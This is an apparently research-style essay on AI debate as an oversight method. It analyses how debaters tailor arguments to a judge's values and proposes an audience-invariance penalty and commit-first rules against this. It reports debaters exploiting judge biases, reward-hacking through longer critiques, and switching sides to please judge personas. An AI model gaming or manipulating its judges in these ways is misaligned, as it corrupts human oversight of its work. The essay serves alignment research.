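# Penalties and commitment rules that stop AI debaters from tailoring arguments to the judge

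## AI debate and the problem of arguing to a particular judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot easily check. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game, in which both debaters see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth and exposing the opponent's mistakes, and the judge can reach sound verdicts on questions they could not have answered alone.

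Versions of the game differ on who picks the sides. Irving and colleagues let each debater choose an answer, even the same one as its opponent, because they did not want to reward any model for fooling the judge. Many later experiments assign the sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, assigned two copies of a language model opposite answers to a reading-comprehension question and trained the model on debates against itself. They rewarded each speech based on an estimate of how confident the judge, a second language model, would be in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. After this training, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate.

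*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent format from Google DeepMind. One player, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

In all of these set-ups, the reward depends only on the judge's decision, so a debater earns just as much by exploiting a quirk of the judge as by making a better case. Debaters tend to learn such quirks in training. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured long answers, and Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Debate held up better than training against the same judge with no critic, but only after the researchers capped the length of critiques. They think debaters will probably learn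 to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

Human judges also have biases that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness: anchoring on early information, overlooking logical fallacies, deference to jargon, or a preference for length. Across 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Half the rewrites favoured the side accusing the true culprit and half favoured the other side, so the shift reflects persuasion rather than accuracy. The figure probably overstates the effect of a random rhetorical trick, since Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge.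 However, every participant assigned to a given debate read the same text, regardless of their beliefs, and Liu and colleagues expect personalised versions to leave more room for manipulation.

### Questions with no answer key

Kenton and colleagues could tell when their judge was wrong because mathematics problems have answers, and Liu and colleagues could because they knew who had committed each crime. A debate over whether a city should close its main street to cars has no correct verdict to check the judge's decision against. Two people could agree on all the facts, such as where the traffic would go and what would happen to the shops, and still disagree because one cares more about clean air and the other about leaving traders and drivers to make their own choices. A researcher who looks only at who won therefore cannot tell whether the winner made better arguments or was better at working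 out what would persuade that judge.

A debater can often learn or guess the judge's outlook, which on a question of value may affect the verdict more than any single piece of evidence. Irving and colleagues discussed part of this problem in 2018 under the name belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They granted that someone might trust debate to tell a cat from a dog but doubt it on complex moral questions. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments toward a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, which help when the jurors make different mistakes but can make things worse when they share a bias.

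If debaters can choose their sides and both know that the judge dislikes traffic restrictions, both have a reason to argue for keeping the cars, and neither has a reason to point out what is wrong with that position. Assigning sides ensures that one debater opposes it, but both can still choose their claims to suit the judge.

### The street and its four judges

A judge profile is whatever a debater knows or can infer about the judge. For the main-street question, suppose each judge is committed to either commercial freedom or environmental protection, and has the knowledge of either a traffic engineer or a layperson. This gives four profiles. Suppose also that a debater is assigned to argue that the city should close the street. The table shows two ways the debater's opening might vary with the profile (the traffic figures are invented).

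| Judge profile | Opening that varies only in clarity | Opening that varies with the judge's values |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial freedom, traffic engineer | Through trips are 70% of peak flow, and the ring road's junctions have the spare capacity to absorb them. | Closure raises footfall, and footfall raises turnover. |
| Commercial freedom, layperson | At rush hour, seven cars in ten are only passing through, and the ring road has room for them. | More people on foot means more customers for the shops. |
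| Environmental protection, traffic engineer | Through trips are 70% of peak flow, and the ring road's junctions have the spare capacity to absorb them. | Closure cuts roadside nitrogen dioxide. |
| Environmental protection, layperson | At rush hour, seven cars in ten are only passing through, and the ring road has room for them. | The air on the street will be cleaner to breathe. |

In the middle column, the debater adapts the wording only to what the judge knows, not to the judge's politics. The engineer and the layperson get the same claim and the same evidence, in words each can understand. This is a clarity adjustment, a change in explanation, vocabulary or detail that helps a judge understand the same argument. In the right-hand column, the debater changes the claim itself to suit the judge's outlook, leaving out the air for the judge who cares about commerce and the shops for the judge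 who cares about the air. This is value-targeted adaptation, a change in claims, evidence or appeals made because of the judge's moral or political outlook.

Value-targeted adaptation does not require lying, and everything in the right-hand column could be true. The problem is that the debater selects points to suit each judge, so the city may learn little from the verdict beyond which judge it appointed. The right-hand column also contains clarity adjustments, such as telling the engineer about nitrogen dioxide and the layperson about cleaner air. Real arguments will usually mix the two kinds of adaptation, and some changes will be hard to classify. If the debater drops a technical caveat for the layperson, it may be simplifying, or it may be hiding a weakness that this judge would not think to ask about.

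### What models do when they know the judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment on tailoring to the judge. It tests whether a model that can choose its side sticks with the view it already holds or switches to the one the judge seems to hold.

To measure the models' beliefs, Carro and colleagues first collected 300 subjective questions: 200 moral choices, 50 moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, the reader is a teacher who catches a struggling student cheating in an exam and has to decide whether to ignore it. The researchers put every question five times to each of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini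 2.0 Flash. Each model had to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and the researchers treated its most frequent answer as its position. They then reworded the questions and discarded any for which even one model's position changed, which left 145.

The models answered those questions very consistently. Carro and colleagues measured how much the answers varied over repeated runs, on a scale from 0 (the same answer every time) to about 1.10, and the four averages lay between 0.011 and 0.021. Consistency is a minimal definition of belief, and they call their own method relatively weak. It is enough here because it shows the position each model takes when it has no judge to address.

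For each model and question, the researchers then wrote by hand a judge persona likely to hold the view opposite to the model's. Where a model had put doing one's duty above retribution, for example, the persona was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The researchers told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, described the persona, and asked which of the two stances it would defend. In a control condition, they gave the model the same question and goal but no persona.

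Models frequently abandoned their earlier position when the judge's persona seemed to oppose it, and rarely did so when the prompt left the judge undescribed. The pattern held for all four models, both in debate and in consultancy, a format in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. The difference was statistically significant in both formats (p < 0.0001 on a test for paired yes-or-no outcomes). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so having an opponent did not reliably keep the models to their own view.

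The prompt asked for persuasion, so a model that switched sides was arguably following instructions. That only partly excuses the switch, because a reward for winning also pushes a debater to persuade. I also have a small doubt about the control. Every persona opposed the model's view, and without one that agreed, the experiment cannot fully separate moving toward the judge from being unsettled by any vivid description of a judge. I would guess that moving toward the judge explains most of the effect.

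The larger limit is that the debaters never argued before the judge they were told to expect. The persona appeared in the prompt for choosing a side and in the prompts for both debaters' opening arguments, but the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no persona and was instructed to stay analytical and objective. Carro and colleagues therefore showed that models change which side they choose, but not that tailoring persuades the judge it targets. They also did not compare what a model argued for the same side with and without a persona, because the control condition ended once the model had named its stance. The equivalent in the street example is debaters deciding to oppose the closure after learning that the judge values commercial freedom. The study did not test whether a debater with a fixed side would replace an argument about clean air with one about shop takings.

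In the debates that followed, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had started with, so switching sides to please the imagined judge looks like a poor strategy when the actual judge is objective. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same stance in roughly 85% of the repeated debates on a given question, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If it shared the debaters' moral leanings, which seems likely on questions such as whether to cheat in an exam, part of their advantage may have come from the judge already agreeing with them. Debaters may therefore still gain by tailoring arguments to the beliefs of a judge that has been told to be objective.

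### A penalty and a rule

An audience-invariance penalty lowers a debater's reward in training when its arguments differ across counterfactual profiles, which are versions of one debate prompt that differ only in the judge profile. In the street example, a trainer would have the debater argue for closure before each of the four judges, compare the four arguments, and reduce the reward in proportion to the difference. The trainer picks the penalty weight, which sets how much reward the debater loses per unit of difference. The debater still sees the judge profile, but the penalty is meant to remove any gain in reward from using it for value-targeted adaptation. Much depends on which differences the comparison counts, since a crude comparison would penalize the debater for explaining junction capacity to a layperson.

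The commit-first rule changes the debate but not the reward. Debaters submit their arguments, and the organisers lock them, before anyone assigns or reveals the judge. A debater arguing for closure would have to write one case without knowing which of the four judges will read it. It could still guess who usually judges such questions and write for that person. This is one form of residual adaptation, the dependence on the judge that remains after a safeguard is in place. The rule also prevents the debater from fitting its explanation to what the judge knows.

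Irving and colleagues tested a loosely related rule. Two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could change its false answer during play, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one false answer at the start. Commitment clearly restricted the liar, but the liar committed only to a claim, not to its arguments. Both players also faced the same fixed judge throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding the judge.

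No published work appears to have trained debaters with an audience-invariance penalty, although a small or recent experiment could easily have escaped notice. The closest precedent is the word limit that Kenton and colleagues placed on critiques. They set it at 50, 100 or 150 words, and a critic that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. This kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that critics sometimes lacked the space to make a point with enough nuance and clarity. Encouragingly, a penalty on the arguments themselves can steady debate training, but it can also make the arguments less clear. This penalty applied only to length and involved no comparison between judges.

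Most work on judges' prior beliefs has focused on the judge rather than the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 human participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic debate condition, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers recorded participants' prior beliefs but did not show them to the debaters, so people can evidently revise a mistaken belief in response to arguments that nobody tailored to them, at least on questions of fact. The paper describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge and leaves remedies aimed at the debaters to future work.

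Evidence for the penalty must therefore come from related training problems. The most useful evidence comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same whether or not the prompt contains a feature that should not matter, such as a user's stated opinion on a question of fact. Debaters are probably a harder case, because the reward for winning encourages them to use the judge profile while the penalty discourages it.

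## Deciding whether the same argument for every judge would help

Whether giving every judge the same argument would help depends on how much tailoring helps a debater win and whether the requirement makes the debater more honest. The reward for winning encourages a debater to use the judge profile only if tailoring wins debates. Even without tailoring, a single argument can mislead every judge. Experiments on persuasion by language models give a rough estimate of the gains from tailoring. The most useful guide to the effect on honesty is a 1989 economic model of one speaker with two audiences.

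### What tailoring gains

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) recounts two early experiments that suggested large gains from tailoring. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. ChatGPT messages matched to the reader's preferences were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied 900 people in conversation with GPT-4 or with human persuaders. GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. That last comparison doesn't separate the effect of having personal information from the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human.

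Little other evidence of this kind is available to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found seven studies comparing language models with human persuaders that were suitable for combining. Only one of the 12 effect sizes came from a personalised condition, in the study by Salvi and colleagues.

Larger experiments found much smaller gains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked with 76,977 adults in the UK. One of 19 language models tried to move each person toward a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

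- They added the person's initial attitude, and the reasons for it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with the participants' attitudes, demographics and politics.
- They trained a reward model on the same details to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Across all three methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No single method added more than 1 point in any of their studies. The reward model is the closest of the three to debate training because it was trained on what had changed people's minds, but it only selected from replies that another model had written. A debater trained directly against judges it has information about might find more to exploit.

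The same experiments tested moral reframing, a strategy close to value-targeted adaptation that presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. It did significantly worse than a basic prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. A prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an automated fact-checker rated only 62% of claims accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under the others. A debater may therefore gain more from making many doubtful claims than from studying its judge, and neither safeguard would prevent that.

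*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Removing facts cut the persuasive effect by more than half, while removing personalisation made no significant difference. An experiment by Argyle and colleagues found some benefit from tailoring, but *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes this benefit as modest compared with a well-written generic message.

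Tailoring can also backfire if the persuader misjudges its audience. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with 658 and 642 people in the United States. Each participant read six social media posts appealing for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, while others addressed a group defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. That group was either the reader's own or its opposite, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for young, secular, left-leaning women.

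In the first experiment, matched posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones, and mismatched posts reduced donations slightly. The overall effect of personalisation was only marginally significant (p = 0.069) once the researchers accounted for the fixed bonus. In the second experiment, matched posts drew an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%, so addressing the wrong group barely reduced donations compared with a generic post.

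Readers' ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts were more consistent. In both experiments, readers found matched posts no more persuasive than generic ones, and mismatched posts less persuasive. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings in the second experiment were 4.93 for matched posts, 4.94 for generic and 4.55 for mismatched.

A debater that has to guess its judge's traits takes the same risk. On those ratings, the risk isn't worth taking, because a correct guess gains nothing and a wrong one loses 0.39 points. Tailoring looks better on the donations in the second experiment, where a correct guess gains 2.6 percentage points and a wrong one loses 0.1. The mismatched posts also got every trait wrong at once, which is a worse mistake than most debaters would make, so it is hard to say whether uncertainty about the judge would be enough to deter a debater from tailoring.

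Adapting to a person's reactions during a conversation might make an AI more persuasive than knowing a fixed profile of them would. Wei, Qu and colleagues (*Sensed but Not Told*, 2026) gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of the person it was arguing with, and instructed it to infer their state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than a version without the signals. Over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward its position (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). With only 24 participants, this is weak evidence at most, but it is relevant to debates in which the judge asks questions between speeches.

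The average gain from tailoring is probably small. It could still matter in a debate, where a slight shift in the judge's opinion can reverse a close verdict and training reinforces anything that wins slightly more often. An average can also hide a debater that has learned in training to target only easily swayed judges. And models may tailor even when it gains them nothing. The debaters that Carro and colleagues tested switched sides to please a judge who was not actually there. The case for requiring the same argument for every judge therefore depends largely on whether it would make the arguments more honest.

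### One speaker and two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states the world is in and two listeners who do not. Each listener chooses between two actions, one right for her in state 1 and the other in state 2. The speaker's message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not directly affect his payoff or commit him to anything, and the listeners cannot check it.

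The speaker earns v₁ in state 1 or v₂ in state 2 if the first listener takes the right action for that state, and nothing from her if she takes the wrong one. The corresponding amounts for the second listener are w₁ and w₂. If an amount is negative, the speaker prefers that the listener take the wrong action in that state.

Suppose the speaker is alone with the first listener and she believes him. In state 1 he gets v₁ if he tells the truth and zero if he lies, so he has no reason to lie if v₁ is at least zero. The same is true of v₂ in state 2. He will therefore be honest in private only if neither number is negative. If either is, he will lie in that state, and a listener who understands his interests will ignore him.

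When he speaks to both listeners at once, his message affects both, so telling the truth earns him v₁ + w₁ in state 1 and v₂ + w₂ in state 2. Honesty in public requires both sums to be non-negative. A speaker who would be honest with each listener alone will therefore be honest in public. The reverse does not hold, because a gain with one listener can outweigh a loss with the other. The table shows three cases.

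| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Honest in private? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | With neither listener | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | Only with the first | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | Only with the first | No |

Under mutual discipline, the speaker would lie to the first listener in state 2 if they were alone, because telling the truth would lower his payoff by 1. In public, the same lie would also lose him the payoff of 3 he receives when the second listener gets it right, so he tells the truth. Under one-sided discipline, he always wants to mislead the second listener, but he would lose more by misleading the first than he would gain by misleading the second. He therefore tells the truth in public, and the second listener learns something he would never have told her in private.

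Under subversion, the speaker again wants to mislead only the second listener, but he now has more at stake with her than with the first. He would be honest with the first listener in private, but telling the truth in public gains him 1 with the first listener and loses him 2 with the second, so the first listener can no longer trust him either.

Farrell and Gibbons suggest everyday examples of both effects. A politician who wants everyone's vote is not believable when he privately tells liberals or conservatives that he is on their side, but he may be believable when he speaks to both groups together. A referee may write a less honest letter of recommendation if the candidate will read it. With more than two states, the speaker may reveal part of the truth in public and hide the rest, and discipline becomes harder to distinguish from subversion.

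### When one argument makes a debater more honest

A debater that has to give every judge the same argument is in a position similar to the public speaker's. It may face only one judge, but it has to choose one argument for all the judges it might face, and its expected reward is an average over them. The commit-first rule creates this situation directly, and an audience-invariance penalty comes close if its weight is high enough.

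The first question is which side is right. Suppose that, by standards both judges accept, the city would do better to close its main street in state 1 and leave it open in state 2. A debater arguing for closure wants both judges to choose closure in either state. If each judge is worth 1, telling the truth gains the debater 1 with each judge in state 1 and loses it 1 with each in state 2, for totals of 2 and −2. The debater is tempted to mislead both judges in the same direction, so requiring one argument does not make it more honest about the verdict.

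Requiring the same argument for every judge can help when the judges would support a policy on conflicting grounds. Suppose a judge who values commercial freedom will support the closure only if most delivery vans can still get in, while a judge who values environmental protection will support it only if most are kept out. A debater arguing to each judge separately would promise each one what they wanted to hear, but it cannot make both promises in the same argument.

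A reward for winning is not quite enough to produce mutual discipline here, although this looks like a case of it. In state 1 most vans can get in, and in state 2 most cannot. With the commercial judge, telling the truth gains the debater 1 in state 1 and loses it 1 in state 2. With the environmental judge, it is the other way round. Either claim wins one judge and loses the other, so the two payoffs sum to zero in each state, and the debater has no reason to prefer either truth or lies.

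Even that balance depends on the two kinds of judge being equally common. If 60% of judges value commerce, the debater does best to promise access for vans every time, whether or not it is true. When the promise is false, requiring one argument would then give every judge the same false claim. The speaker in the mutual discipline case stays honest because he gains 3 when the truth suits a listener and loses only 1 when it does not. For a debater rewarded only for winning, the gain and the loss are the same size.

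An opponent and checkable evidence, both absent from Farrell and Gibbons's model, could give the debater a reason to tell the truth. Suppose that 60% of judges value commerce and that most vans would in fact be kept out. Suppose also that the opponent can disprove a false claim about the vans with probability c, and that a debater caught lying loses. Telling the truth wins the other 40% of judges. Lying wins the 60% who value commerce, but only if the debater isn't caught, so on average it wins 60% × (1 − c) of judges. Telling the truth wins more judges on average once c is above one third. If 80% of judges value commerce, c has to be above three quarters.

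By contrast, a debater that knows it is facing the commercial judge is certain to lose if it tells the truth, so it does better by lying unless the opponent is certain to expose the lie. In this example, requiring the same argument for every judge and having an opponent together make the debater honest, though neither would be enough alone. This result depends on judges deciding against a debater who makes a false claim. Some judges will miss the rebuttal, or ignore it because they like the conclusion.

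Many reasons for a policy do not conflict. The closure could both bring the shops more customers and make the air cleaner, and neither claim puts off the judge who cares about the other. A debater that has to give every judge the same argument can make both points. If the claim about the air is false, it may still persuade the environmental judge without putting off the commercial judge. Requiring one argument does not make the debater more honest here, but it does give each judge a fuller case. The opponent would not supply the missing point, because a debater arguing against the closure has no reason to mention one of its benefits.

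Requiring one argument for every judge can also make a debater less candid, as in the subversion case. Suppose the forecast of traffic on the ring road has a wide margin of error. A traffic engineer might trust the debater more for admitting this, while a layperson might take it as a sign of a weak case. A debater free to tailor its argument would tell the engineer about the margin of error, but one that has to write a single argument, mostly for laypeople, would probably leave it out. The opponent has good reason to mention it, but can do so only if it knows about it.

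A speaker can also satisfy the requirement by saying very little. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker can sometimes do better by revealing nothing, even when he could be honest in public. In the mutual discipline case, if the first listener would take the action for state 1 without information and the second would take the action for state 2, the speaker earns 3 in either state by staying silent and 2 by telling the truth. Their example is a boss who wants to keep two candidates for the same promotion, and so tells neither who will get it.

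A debater could do the same by calling the closure balanced without saying how many vans would get in. The commercial judge might imagine plenty and the environmental judge hardly any. Every judge would hear the same argument, so an audience-invariance penalty would not lower the debater's reward. The opponent would have to ask for the number, and the judge would have to notice if no answer came.

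### Testing the two-audience model

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students playing for money. In each round, one student saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "heads" or "tails" to one or two receivers, who saw only the message and chose an action. The students played 18 rounds with one receiver and then 20 with two, and their roles and partners changed at random. Each two-receiver game combined two of the one-receiver games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

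| Case | Truthful messages to each receiver in private | Truthful messages in public | Prediction for public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 43.1% and 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 95.8% and 72.2% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97.2% and 72.2% | 79.7% | 50% |

A rate of 50% means the message carries no information about the coin. Both kinds of discipline worked almost as well as the model predicts. Subversion was weaker. Senders told the truth less often than in private with the receiver whose interests they shared, but much more often than predicted. The researchers compared each two-receiver game with its two private versions, including games in which the second receiver should have made no difference. In all ten comparisons, senders changed their behaviour, or kept it the same, as predicted.

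Receivers did so in eight. Their clearest mistake came under one-sided discipline, where the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's should have trusted the public message. These receivers acted on it only 17.2% of the time, although 92.2% of the messages were true. They had acted on the same sender's private messages 55.6% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think they focused on their own conflict with the sender and ignored the effect of the other receiver. Such mistakes became less common as the students gained experience.

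Other experiments have been less encouraging. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that speaking in public made senders more honest, but by much less than the theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, studied a firm with a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. The competitors learned some true information from the firm's messages, yet they made no better decisions than they could have made without any messages.

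If judges make the same mistake as the Princeton receivers, they may distrust an honest argument because the debater obviously wants to win. Organisers could tell them that the debater had to write the same argument for judges with opposite values. That might not be enough on its own, since the students could see the sender's payoffs from both receivers and still misjudged the message. Practice rounds with feedback would probably help more and be easier to arrange for an AI judge than for a human one.

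## Choosing what must stay the same and writing the judge profiles

An audience-invariance penalty needs a definition of "the same argument". Two speeches in favour of closing the main street might share only their conclusion, or they might make all the same claims in slightly different words. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe requirements of this kind as a rule that whenever two prompts are related in one specified way, the model's answers to them must be related in another. For debate, the prompts are counterfactual judge profiles, and the trainer has to choose which parts of the arguments should match.

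### What to hold constant

The loosest requirement is that the debater takes the same side for every judge. This would penalise the models that Carro and colleagues tested, which switched sides to suit the judge. It rules out almost no legitimate behaviour, except on questions whose right answer depends on the judge, such as whether this particular person should give up their car. But it has no effect when the organisers assign the sides.

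In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued political propositions with four language models. In one condition, users with different politics defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. The models were still more receptive to the left-wing users, so a model judge may well respond to the reasons even when the side is fixed.

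Comparing **factual claims** catches a debater that tells one judge that vans will be allowed and another that they will be banned. But if every difference in claims counts, the comparison also penalises giving a layperson background they may need, such as the fact that exhaust fumes contain nitrogen dioxide, which a traffic engineer already knows. Penalising only contradictions would avoid this but would miss a debater that mentions only the effect on shops to one judge and only the effect on air quality to another.

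Comparing the **evidence** catches more of this selection. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists, among the ways a model can pander to a user, leaving out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. A debater does something similar if it shows the air-quality readings only to the judge who cares about the air. The drawback is that some evidence is useful only to some judges. An engineer can check the assumptions behind a model of the junctions, while a layperson may learn more from a simple count of cars. A trainer could treat the two as equivalent because they support the same claim, but then the debater could also cite whichever source each judge trusts, such as the chamber of commerce for one and an environmental charity for the other.

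Comparing the values a speech appeals to is the most direct way to catch value-targeted adaptation, but many appeals are implicit. "Footfall raises turnover" is a factual claim that a debater might choose only because the judge cares about commerce. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT's answers to users whose politics it could infer from their opinions. Even when the answers covered the same topics, their reasoning and vocabulary varied. "Economy" and "local" appeared more often for the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" for the Democratic one. A penalty on values can also forbid a fair reply, because a debater who is asked what the closure would mean for traders has to talk about traders.

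A debater could give every judge the same claims, evidence and values but spend five sentences on the shops and half a sentence on the air for one judge, and do the reverse for another. Comparing **order and emphasis** catches this. If the comparison also measures confidence, it can catch what *From Preference Data to Personalization* calls certainty matching, in which a model expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants because the user seems more or less certain. But a layperson may need three sentences on junction capacity where an engineer needs one, so it makes sense to compare emphasis only between judges with the same knowledge.

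The strictest requirement is identical **wording**. Wording can affect a model's answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models matched pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. These models were answering questions, not judging debates, but a model judge might react similarly to "car ban" and "pedestrianisation". Penalising all differences in wording would rule out every adjustment for clarity, so it is probably better to compare only loaded terms.

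Which parts of the speeches to compare depends on which attribute of the judge has changed. Two judges who differ only in outlook rarely need different speeches, so the trainer can compare claims, evidence, values, emphasis and loaded terms. If the judges differ only in knowledge, the trainer can compare the main claims and reasons and let background, detail and wording vary. Training can be selective in this way. For example, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reward a model for showing one chosen behaviour equally often across related prompts and leave the rest of its response free to vary.

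### Writing the four profiles

Suppose the closure allows deliveries only before 10 a.m. The table gives a profile for each of the four judges, with invented extracts from speeches in favour of closure.

| Profile in the debater's prompt | Permitted difference | Forbidden difference |
|---|---|---|
| On local questions, the judge gives most weight to the freedom of traders and drivers. The judge has long experience of modelling road traffic. | Loading ends at 10:00. Later kerbside demand is 15% of the daily total, within the capacity of the side-street bays. | Shops will still get deliveries every morning. |
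| On local questions, the judge gives most weight to the freedom of traders and drivers. The judge has no experience of modelling road traffic. | Deliveries end at ten in the morning. About one van in seven comes later than that, and the side streets have room for those. | Shops will still get deliveries every morning. |
| On local questions, the judge gives most weight to the protection of air and wildlife. The judge has long experience of modelling road traffic. | Loading ends at 10:00. Later kerbside demand is 15% of the daily total, within the capacity of the side-street bays. | Delivery vans will be gone by ten every morning. |
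| On local questions, the judge gives most weight to the protection of air and wildlife. The judge has no experience of modelling road traffic. | Deliveries end at ten in the morning. About one van in seven comes later than that, and the side streets have room for those. | Delivery vans will be gone by ten every morning. |

In the middle column, every judge learns about the ten o'clock limit and what happens to the later vans. In the right-hand column, both sentences are true, but only the judges who care about the air hear about the limit.

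The trainer should change one attribute at a time. Comparing the two engineers, or the two laypeople, isolates the effect of outlook. Comparing the commercial engineer with the environmental layperson changes both attributes, so any difference could come from either. Pairing each outlook with each level of knowledge also shows whether the debater tailors its argument to the judge's values only when the judge is unlikely to notice. For example, the debater might hide the delivery limit from a commercially minded layperson but not from an engineer who would ask about loading.

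The number of profiles grows quickly as attributes are added. Two attributes with two options each give four profiles, and five give 32. Elbouanani and colleagues crossed five political orientations with three levels of competence and three styles of argument to get 45 kinds of user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues produced 2,700 user biographies from ideology, race, gender, age and education. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave each persona only one attribute because testing every combination would have taken too much computation. For the penalty, a trainer could sample pairs of profiles from a large set instead of comparing every pair.

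The profiles in the table have the same number of words, and they should appear in the same place in the prompt in case position matters. A profile's style can affect a model independently of the information about the person. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled users' race and gender to three models in several ways and asked for medical, legal and salary advice. In their analysis of race, the reading difficulty of the prompt predicted the advice for every model and every type of question. The wording of the debate question, "Should the city ban cars from its main street?", should also stay the same because it may itself be a cue. Weeber and colleagues used five variations of each cue, which is a sensible way to keep a result from depending on one phrasing.

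The set should also include a version with no profile, to show which way the debater moves. If the speeches for the commercial and environmental judges differ, the debater may be tailoring to one of them or to both. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used a baseline without a biography, which showed that models moved towards both liberal and conservative users. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that model judges with human personas reached the right verdict 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Knowing the persona did not visibly reduce accuracy, but those debates concerned questions of fact.

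A prompt with no profile may not be neutral. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT's answers to a user with no stated opinions most closely resembled its answers to the Democratic persona in one of their set-ups. Two of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested assumed that nearly every user was white unless the prompt suggested otherwise. Training a debater to match its no-profile speech could therefore teach it to write for the judge it assumes by default. The method Imran and colleagues propose can instead pull behaviour towards the average across all prompts. Removing the profile also shortens the prompt, so it would help to add a version that replaces the profile with two uninformative sentences.

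### A definition that permits clarity adjustments

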